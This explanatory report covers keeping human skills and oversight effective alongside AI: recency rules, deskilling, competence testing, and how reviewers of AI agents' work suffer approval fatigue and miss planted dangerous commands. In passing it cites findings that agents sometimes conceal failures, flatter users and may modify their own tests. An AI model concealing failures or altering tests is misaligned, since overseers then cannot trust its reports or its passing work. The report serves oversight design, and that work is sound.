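### Airline pilots

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* section bars airline pilots from duty on a type of aircraft unless they have made at least three take-offs and three landings in that type within the past 90 days. Take-offs and landings in an approved simulator count. According to FLYING's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, relief pilots on international flights routinely use a simulator to meet the requirement, and many domestic pilots did so during the pandemic.

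A pilot who falls short of the routine requirement has to meet a harder one to return. The pilot must make three take-offs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot, who evaluates other pilots. One take-off must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach to the lowest limit the airline may use. The check pilot must certify that the returning pilot is proficient, and can ask for more manoeuvres first.

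The rule ensures recent practice of take-offs and landings but does not cover automation. Pilots usually fly these phases by hand for a few minutes, often with the flight director on. They could meet the rule for years without navigating by radio beacons or working out their position with no map display. These are among the skills that pilots struggled with most in Casner and colleagues' simulator study.

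| | Reactor operators, older rules | Reactor operators, newer rules | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Set by each plant's approved programme | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days |
| Return after a gap | 40 supervised hours | Set by each plant's approved programme | Three supervised take-offs and landings, one with a simulated engine failure |
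| What the practice rule does not count | Time spent controlling the plant by hand | Depends on the programme | Flying without automation |

### Encouraging manual flying without measuring it

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, in training and on ordinary flights. That July, an Asiana Airlines aircraft crashed short of the runway in San Francisco after its crew misunderstood the automation and let the speed fall too low.

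Three years after the alert, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* that the FAA had no way to determine whether pilots were flying manually more often. Senior officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines, and only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said its pilots rarely or never encountered.

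None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend on manual flying. The FAA tested pilots on take-offs, landings and abnormal events, but it let them use various levels of automation. A pilot who conducted these tests told the auditors that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid mistakes. A test of unaided competence therefore has to require that the automation be off.

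Pilots' own accounts could not replace records either. The Inspector General described a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study in which 30 experienced airline pilots flew using only basic instruments. Although 80 percent said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, the group's average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA's standard of 4.

The Inspector General recommended that the FAA develop measures of how well pilots monitor the aircraft and standards for whether they get enough opportunity to maintain their manual skills. The FAA rejected measures as a basis for training but offered guidance on monitoring duties. On manual skills, it pointed to a training rule it had published in 2013. The Inspector General left both recommendations open because guidance on duties would not give airlines a way to measure how well pilots monitor, and the FAA had not explained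 how it knew the training rule would provide enough manual practice.

That rule required simulator training to cover manual arrivals and departures, stall recovery and flight without reliable airspeed readings, with a deadline in 2019. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular for airlines, said every pilot should be fully capable of flying manually. It recommended that airlines identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights and regularly review their policies using operational data. The circular is only advisory, and as of July 2026 the 90-day rule still did not count manual flying.

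Pilots now get more manual training than in 2013, but a training requirement doesn't measure how much each pilot practises. An employer that uses AI can easily measure practice, because its software can log every case that a person judged before seeing the AI's output.

### Scheduled work without the AI

Some evidence from pilots suggests that recent practice matters more than long experience. Gan and Gan cite a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance more strongly than total experience or time since flight school. The study did not randomly assign how much the pilots practiced, so those with more practice may have differed in other ways. Still, an employer should not assume that 20 years in a job will preserve the skills of someone who has stopped doing it unaided.

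Unaided work may not be enough to keep operators competent. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they still did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI. If AI caused the fall, that much routine unaided work did not prevent it. Unaided colonoscopies also give doctors little feedback, since nobody points out the growths they miss. An employer that schedules AI-free days should therefore have someone check a sample of the results and show staff their mistakes.

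Staff can also practice by judging each case before they see the AI's answer. This fits into ordinary work and produces a record of their unaided performance. The AI's answer then gives them immediate feedback, but they can learn its mistakes, so they also need cases that experts have settled. They may also look less carefully when they know the AI's answer is coming. The clinical studies that used this order measured decisions, not whether participants kept their skill over months or years, so they can't show whether judging first prevents deskilling.

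### Simulation with feedback

Operators can use a simulator to practice handling events that are too rare or dangerous to practice in ordinary work. Medical education provides good evidence for this kind of practice. Gan and Gan cite research by McGaghie and colleagues in which simulation with deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on specific weaknesses with feedback, outperformed traditional clinical training for particular skills. But Gan and Gan warn that designed exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet in routine work.

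Predictable exercises can also teach skills that work only in the exercise. In a 2013 NASA study described by the Inspector General, pilots faced abnormal events that were either scripted, as is common in airline training, or less predictable. The responses they had practised did not necessarily carry over to conditions closer to a real flight. The study recommended turning off the automation in training so that pilots learn to recognise a problem without its alerts. For people who review scans or documents, this means mixing errors with sound cases and not telling them beforehand which kind of error to expect.

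Simulation is much easier for work like reading scans than for flying. A radiologist needs only a set of old scans, the correct answers and a way to hide the AI's markings. But the hospital has to keep the set current. The newer reactor rules require plants to keep testing their simulators and to promptly correct any differences from the real plant or justify leaving them. A hospital could similarly replace old scans when it buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients.

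### Training on the AI's mistakes

Reviewers may do better if they know where the AI tends to fail. A hospital could show radiologists 20 bleeds that its software missed, explain what the bleeds have in common, and then test the radiologists on new examples. The test needs new examples because the radiologists could recognise the original 20 from memory.

The evidence that training protects against automation bias is weak. Parasuraman and Manzey doubted that it works, and the physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed ChatGPT advice despite their AI training. That trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without eliminating it. A general course on AI also differs from practice on one system's mistakes. An employer could test whether such practice helps by giving it to a random half of its reviewers first, then comparing how often each half rejects wrong advice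 and accepts right advice.

This training can also go out of date. If an update removes the mistakes reviewers have learned to expect, they may keep looking for those mistakes and miss new ones.

People who work with AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal, need broader training. Gan and Gan cite interviews with software developers that found overseeing agents involves planning and monitoring as well as reviewing the result. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) investigated whether training can efficiently teach people the teamwork skills this work requires. Someone could coordinate well with an agent and still be unable to do its work during an outage, so an employer that trains its staff in teamwork would still need to test them separately without the agent.

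### Job rotation

Rotation moves people between AI-assisted work and jobs where they do the task themselves. For example, a benefits office could keep one team that calculates irregular incomes by hand and have every official spend a month there each year. The office would always have some officials with recent practice, and it could compare the manual team's decisions with the AI's.

The main argument for rotation is that skills fade without use, but this does not show how often people should rotate. A month of practice each year may be too little if much of the skill fades in the other eleven. Rotating through many jobs also leaves less practice for each one. Under the 90-day rule for pilots, take-offs and landings in one type of aircraft normally do not count towards another.

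The office also has to include every job that a decision depends on. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, its submissions rose by 59.8 percent and its list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 31.9 percent, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. An office could likewise have plenty of officials who can spot a suspicious income during an outage but too few who can decide what to do about it.

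### Protected practice for juniors

For juniors the risk is never-skilling, because the AI may take over the simple cases that prepared their seniors for difficult ones.

Tsim and colleagues propose using four categories to decide, task by task, how trainees use AI. The table gives their descriptions of the categories and adds illustrative examples for a trainee radiologist.

| Category | How the trainee works | Example |
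|---|---|---|
| Substitute | The AI does a task that the trainee cannot yet do or check | Translating a foreign medical record |
| Complement | The trainee knows the task well, and the AI extends what she can do | Comparing a scan with hundreds of similar ones |
| Aid | The AI supports the trainee, who makes the judgement | Suggesting possible diagnoses for her to assess |
| Non-negotiable | The trainee learns from human experts, without AI | Learning to recognise bleeding on a scan |

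They object to rules that treat a whole year group alike, because the same task may belong in different categories for different trainees. A trainee should also work more independently as she learns. They describe the scheme as a source of testable predictions, so no trial has tested it yet.

Letting trainees choose the category by themselves would be risky. Tsim and colleagues cite a study in which 157 first-year medical students examined virtual patients and at least 95 percent overestimated how well they had done. In another study they cite, with 80 teams, faculty rated diagnostic accuracy at between 23 and 74 percent, while students' confidence ranged from 71 to 86 percent. Many trainees already make the choice without guidance. Tsim and colleagues also cite a survey in which 85.5 percent of medical trainees used AI tools and 97.1 percent had received no formal instruction about them.

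A supervisor could choose the category instead and change it when the trainee passes an unaided test. Banning AI from all training may be too strict. In Shen and Tamkin's programming trial, engineers who asked the AI conceptual questions did about as well on the quiz as those without AI, though they may already have been better learners. A hospital could have trainees read their first several hundred scans without AI. On later scans, they could ask the AI questions after recording their own answer. The hospital would need to reserve some easy scans for trainees, even if the AI could read them faster.

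### A competence programme for radiologists

Suppose a hospital has 12 radiologists who read emergency head scans with software that marks bleeding. The hospital wants them to find bleeding the software misses, and to keep reading safely if the software fails. The programme below combines the reactor and pilot rules with the remedies above. Its numbers are illustrative, and the hospital would have to derive its own from the harm a missed bleed causes.

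| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Entry test | Read 120 old scans with the software off, 60 of them with bleeding. Find at least 54 bleeds and wrongly flag no more than 6 clear scans. Then read 40 scans with the software on, half of them with wrong markings. |
| Minimum practice | Each month, judge 30 live scans before the markings appear, and read 20 old scans with the software off and feedback afterwards. |
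| Periodic test | Repeat the 120-scan test every year with new scans. |
| Retest after a model change | Read 40 scans with the new software on, including known mistakes. |
| After too little practice | Read 50 scans alongside a colleague before reading alone again. |
| After a failed test | Read only with a colleague who checks every scan before the report goes out. Train on the kinds of bleed missed, then pass a test with new scans. |

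The retest after a model change uses the software because an update may change which software mistakes radiologists see and how persuasive those mistakes are. An update does not suddenly change how well they read scans unaided, so a radiologist who fails only this retest but still meets the unaided standard could keep reading without the markings while she learns how the new version fails.

The hospital should expect some failures to be bad luck. A radiologist who finds 95 percent of bleeds and wrongly flags 5 percent of clear scans would fail the 120-scan test about 6 percent of the time. With 12 such radiologists, at least one would fail in about half of all years. A radiologist who finds only 80 percent of bleeds would reach the required 54 about 3 percent of the time, so much weaker readers would rarely pass. The test is unreliable for borderline readers, since one who finds exactly 90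 percent of bleeds would miss that target about 39 percent of the time.

A hospital should therefore start supervising a radiologist as soon as they fail a test, since patients may be at risk, but it shouldn't automatically penalize them. If one failed test could end a career, radiologists would have a strong incentive to share the answers or press for an easier test. The newer reactor rules forbid anything that compromises an examination. A hospital could discourage cheating by drawing each test from a large set of scans and having someone outside the department mark it.

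### What the programme costs

Suppose an old scan takes three minutes to read, and judging a live scan before the markings appear adds one minute. With two software updates a year, each radiologist would spend:

| Activity | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Annual test | 6 |
| Practice on old scans | 12 |
| Judging live scans first | 6 |
| Two retests after updates | 4 |
| Total | 28 |

That is just under 2 percent of a 1,600-hour working year, or 336 hours for all 12 radiologists. The hospital also needs 440 new scans with settled answers each year. If two experts each spend ten minutes per scan, preparing them takes another 147 hours. The total of 483 hours is about 30 percent of one radiologist's working time, not counting the entry tests or any supervision after a failure.

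Preparing a set of scans costs the same for three radiologists as for 30, so small hospitals would save the most by sharing one. The national scheme for British mammogram readers shows this is practical. A hospital that can send urgent scans to skilled colleagues elsewhere during an outage might give its own radiologists less practice, but it would still need to test how they respond to the software's mistakes.

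### Withholding a helpful AI from patients

The programme never turns the software off for a live patient, because that would put some patients at risk so that radiologists could keep up their skills for others.

Suppose radiologists find 95 percent of bleeds with the software and 90 percent without it. If the hospital switched it off for practice with 1,000 patients a year, 100 of them with bleeding, the radiologists would miss ten bleeds instead of five. Suppose also that they would find 90 percent of bleeds during outages with this practice, but only 80 percent without it. If 50 patients with bleeding arrived during outages each year, the practice would prevent five missed bleeds, as many as it caused. With fewer outages, it would do more harm than good.

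Practice on old scans could bring much of the same benefit without that harm. Radiologists could also judge live scans before the software's markings appear. Each patient would still get the software's help, as long as the radiologist sees the markings before she finishes the report. The delay could still matter for a patient who needs surgery within minutes, so the hospital should exclude the most urgent scans from this practice.

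Old recordings are less useful for physical skills, because a doctor cannot learn to steer a colonoscope by watching someone else's examination. She could practise on a simulator. Or the AI could run in the background and show its marks for each part of the bowel only after she has searched it, so that she can go back before the examination ends. The second method would take longer, and going back may be uncomfortable for the patient.

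Withholding the AI altogether is easier to justify when nobody knows whether it helps. If it clearly does, a hospital should first show that no other form of practice would preserve the skill. It should also ask for patients' consent, exclude those at high risk, and stop if doctors' results without the AI fall below a limit set in advance. Hospitals already let trainees treat patients for the sake of future ones, but an experienced doctor stands by to correct them. An AI running in the background could provide some of that correction.

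## Where should human checking go when people cannot check everything?

Practice and tests can keep reviewers competent, but they can find errors only in the work they have time to read, and AI agents can produce work faster than people can check it. Suppose a software team's agents write 400 code changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review properly, for a total of 100 hours. If the team has ten reviewers who can each spend five hours a day on reviews, they have 50 hours, enough to review half the changes.

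If the team still tries to review every change, the queue grows by 200 a day. After 20 working days it holds 4,000 changes, and a new one waits 20 working days for review.

The team can instead approve changes faster, check a sample, sort the changes by risk, or slow production. Suppose 20 of the 400 changes contain a serious error, and a proper review catches 80 percent of errors while one done in half the time catches 50 percent. Suppose also that 16 of the 20 faulty changes are in the half that the team ranks as riskiest.

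| Response | Changes released | Errors caught | Errors released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything properly (needs 100 hours) | 400 | 16 | 4 |
| Review everything in half the time | 400 | 10 | 10 |
| Review a random half | 400 | 8 | 12 |
| Review the riskiest half | 400 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Produce half as many changes | 200 | 8 | 2 |

How the strategies compare depends on the assumed hit rates. Rushing through everything beats reviewing a random half if rushed reviewers catch more than 40 percent of errors, and beats sorting by risk if they catch more than 64 percent. The team can measure its rushed hit rate with planted errors before it decides. Sorting by risk beats random sampling only if the ranking is better than chance, and does worse if most errors are in changes that look safe.

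Of the four options, only slowing production keeps errors at 1 percent of released changes, the same as with full review, but it halves output. The team could also hire ten more reviewers, who would need time to learn the code.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been added to the main code. Records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 show that the company reached its target in the tenth month.

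| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent. Because the total also grew, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

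A reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add, so an approval without comment does not prove that the review was careless. The merge rate does not show that review was working either, because a reviewer who approves everything produces a rate of 100 percent.

The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, is better evidence because it depends on what happens after the merge. It fell slightly. If reviewers had suddenly let through many more changes that broke the product, engineers would probably have had to undo more of them. But the revert rate misses faults that nobody has noticed yet and faults that engineers repair without undoing the original change. It also does not measure whether the code has become harder to maintain. The study by He and colleagues therefore found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but could not rule out some harm.

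The number of harmful changes can also grow while the rate stays flat. If 1 percent of changes are harmful and the number of changes triples, the number of harmful ones triples too. In the study, reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times even though they became a smaller share of all pull requests.

The company was an unusually favourable setting, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects. Evidence from elsewhere also shows less human review as automation increases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. AI-written pull requests were less likely to have a human review than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell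 from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. In projects that were active throughout, it fell only to about 40 percent, so part of the drop came from a change in which projects the data covered.

Review time is an unreliable sign of how careful a review is. At the company, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging than the same developers' other work, after adjusting for size. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, possibly because they were narrower in scope. Pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments than people's did.

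### How developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used software agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Much of the oversight happened before there was any code to review. Developers first configured the agent and worked out a plan with it, then watched it work and reviewed the result.

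Some of them also saved time by assuming that the agent would follow its plan, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. But an agent can depart from its plan, and *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) warns that coding agents may modify their own tests. The interviews cannot show how many errors these shortcuts let through.

Developers know about some of these risks. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Even so, 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones.

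Usage data shows a similar move away from approving every step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, found that in the longest-running sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

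This suggests that people learn to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, though it does not show that they step in at the right moments. Part of the shift may also have come from users adjusting the settings to their taste, since the product at the time required approval of every action by default.

### Does the design of agents weaken oversight?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, and that current designs make this worse. The user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than she can read them and repeatedly asks for her approval, so she stops paying attention to what she approves, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Because she does less of the work herself,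 she also loses track of it and may lose the skill to do it.

They add that this could become a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approval. A tired overseer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If training counts that approval as a success, the agent will produce more such summaries, which weakens the next overseer's check.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. Approval fatigue is well supported, but the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether people lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility. They cite research finding that people prefer AI models that flatter them and that agents sometimes conceal failures. These findings make the loop plausible but do not show that it happens.

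Their remedies fall into six groups. The table gives an example of each and compares it with evidence from earlier studies, most of which did not involve agents.

| Remedy | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Mixed: clinicians who did this often rejected good advice |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work, then presents it for one review | Many users prefer milestones, but their hit rate is unknown |
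| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors, and alerts when reviews get shorter but approvals don't fall | Planted errors measure vigilance well but may not improve it much |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without the AI | Good for particular skills practised with feedback, weak for automation bias |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks and rotation | Plausible, but how often people should rotate is unknown |
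| Role design | No output targets that discourage careful review | Little direct testing |

Some of the monitoring ideas are new and untested, such as checking whether an agent's style changes as its user tires. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may game the measures. They also cite early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance, which gives companies that sell agents a reason to avoid those designs.

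One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This difference makes the job harder, but it doesn't show that people could never learn it. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which suggests that people do adapt to some extent.

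### Deciding which work to check

An organisation that sorts work by risk needs criteria. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list properties of a task that matter when someone delegates it to an AI agent. Four are especially useful for deciding what a person should review:

- **Criticality:** how much harm an error would do. A change to a payment system matters more than a change to a button's colour.
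- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo the result. The team can restore an old version of a web page, but it can't recall an email to every customer.
- **Uncertainty:** how unclear the instructions or circumstances are.
- **Verifiability:** how easily someone can check the result. If a program can prove that a calculation is correct, a person need not repeat it.

The span of control here means how many agents one person can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue, and it depends on the task. In the software team, each reviewer can properly review 20 changes a day, so if one agent writes 40 a day, it alone exceeds a reviewer's span.

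The team should reserve some of its 50 hours for changes that it ranks as less risky. It could spend 40 hours reviewing the 160 changes ranked riskiest and the other ten reviewing a random 40 of the remaining 240. That random sample would gradually show how many errors the ranking misses. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and setting targets for how many pull requests people review and how thoroughly. Without such rules, reviewers under pressure will make those choices one at a time.

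### A tested reallocation: breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people can safely check less comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk of cancer from 1 to 10. At least one radiologist read every examination, and two read those with a score of 10, the highest risk. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

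Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported that radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2 percent fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. False positives did not increase significantly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, which cover interval cancers. These appear after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Readers missed some of these cancers, so they are a good test of whether less reading does harm.

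| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom the readers cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the analysis, the researchers decided to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher with AI, and the top of the confidence interval was just below that limit. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported reading did not increase interval cancers by more than the accepted margin, but did not establish that it reduced them.

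The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra 1.4 cancers would therefore probably not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, so the higher sensitivity may overstate the benefit. The trial also tested the scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

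Sorting by risk has limits even here. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of the same software on past screening mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1 percent. But each gave it to only about 45 percent of interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, one radiologist would have read the rest alone. These cases are difficult because earlier readers had missed the cancer or it was not yet visible, but they show why the first reading still matters.

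The software team could copy this trial's design by randomly assigning changes to full review or to review by risk, then comparing the faults that turn up later. Reproducing its result would be harder, because screening programmes follow women for years and record their cancers, while a security hole may remain unknown until after the team's trial ends.

### When the human check adds almost nothing

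Radiologists in MASAI still did useful work after the reallocation, but an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) found a human check that contributed almost nothing. Auto mode replaces the agent's requests for approval with an automated check that blocks commands it judges dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. The displayed command was fake, so approving it did no damage.

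| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89.0 percent. For a company that already has the automated check, adding people improves detection only if they catch commands the check misses. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, or 5 percent, so using both checks would have raised detection only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

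Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' account of approval fatigue, although the testers who handled more requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The results may not hold for developers protecting their own code, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had little at stake. Anthropic tested its own product and benefits when agents work with fewer interruptions. It did not report how often either check blocked safe commands, so readers cannot calculate d'. But the gap is so large that more motivated users could do several times better and still be far behind.

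In ordinary use, people reject 3 percent of Claude Code's requests to run individual commands but 39 percent of the plans it presents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes approving plans as a way to apply human judgement to the overall strategy, where users most want it. The higher rejection rate shows that people engage more with plans, but not that they reject the bad ones. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design.

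### Remove, move, redesign or withdraw

An organisation that gets a result like this has four options. Suppose officials at a benefits office review 1,000 decisions by an AI, and experts then determine the right answers.

| Claims | AI errors | Errors corrected by officials | Right decisions overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with irregular income | 30 | 9 | 3 | 24 |
| 800 with regular income | 20 | 1 | 17 | 36 |
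| All 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 60 |

The human check does harm overall, because officials overturn twice as many right decisions as wrong ones. Removing it would reduce errors from 60 to 50 and free all the time officials spend checking.

The office would do better if officials reviewed only claims with irregular income. There would be 44 errors, and officials would review a fifth as many claims. But the office chose this group after seeing the results, and the apparent advantage comes from only 12 changed decisions. The office should test the new arrangement on new claims, since the officials may have been lucky on the first ones.

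The office could also redesign the check by requiring a second official to agree before anyone overturns a decision. If this rule stopped 15 of the 20 wrong reversals and 2 of the 10 right ones, 47 errors would remain. Redesign makes most sense when the test points to a particular cause, such as a missing document on the screen. Otherwise the office may spend a year improving a check that people cannot do well in the time available.

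Withdrawing the AI is the right choice if officials do better alone, or if none of the other three arrangements meets the office's minimum standard. If that standard allowed at most 40 errors per 1,000 claims, all three would fail. The office might then withdraw the AI only from claims with irregular income, if officials handle those better without it.

An office that removes the check also has to reconsider whether to use the AI. If the public accepted the system because officials would review its decisions, as Green warned can happen, the office needs to justify the system again without that review. Where the law requires human oversight, the office cannot remove it and has to choose one of the remaining options.

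### Reasons to keep a person other than accuracy

Some people would keep a human check even if it did not reduce errors, because they want somebody to be accountable. A claimant whose payments stop should be able to find out who is responsible and expect that person to explain the decision. But this does not require an official to approve every case. The head of the office can answer for the choice of system, its error rate and the number of staff, and she has more control over these than any reviewer does.

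The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that operator had little control over it. This is a reason to be wary of keeping a reviewer for accountability. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

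Elish's objection applies strongly to approval requests for agents. If only one tester in 20 refuses a dangerous command after 50 requests, blaming the developer who approves the next one punishes her for doing what nearly everyone does. It also gives the company less reason to change the design. Elish's argument still allows people to be held responsible, but only to the extent that they have control. A reviewer who has the file, 15 minutes and the authority to stop a change can fairly be held responsible for a careless approval. If her manager gives her twice as many changes as she can read, the manager should be held responsible for that.

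Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it, is a better reason to keep people involved. An appeal can bring in facts that neither the AI nor the first official had. Contestability requires a person who can reverse a decision after it is made, so the office could move officials from routine approval to appeals. Because many people with good grounds never appeal, the office would still have to recheck a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. When a decision would do immediate harm, such as stopping a family's only income, the office should let people object before it takes effect.

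The last reason is that agents can fail in ways nobody foresaw. Tests with planted errors cover only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every way an agent might fail. A person may notice a problem that no test or automated check was designed to catch. But someone who approves most of the obviously dangerous commands is unlikely to spot a strange new problem at a glance. A few reviewers with enough time to investigate a random sample of cases would probably have a better chance.

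Anthropic still recommends that people review its agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems. That is reasonable, since even an 11 percent miss rate is too high for a command that could destroy a company's data. But the experiment did not test people who review only a few such commands, with time to read them and a real system to protect. A company that follows the advice should plant dangerous commands in a safe copy of its system and measure how many its reviewers catch.
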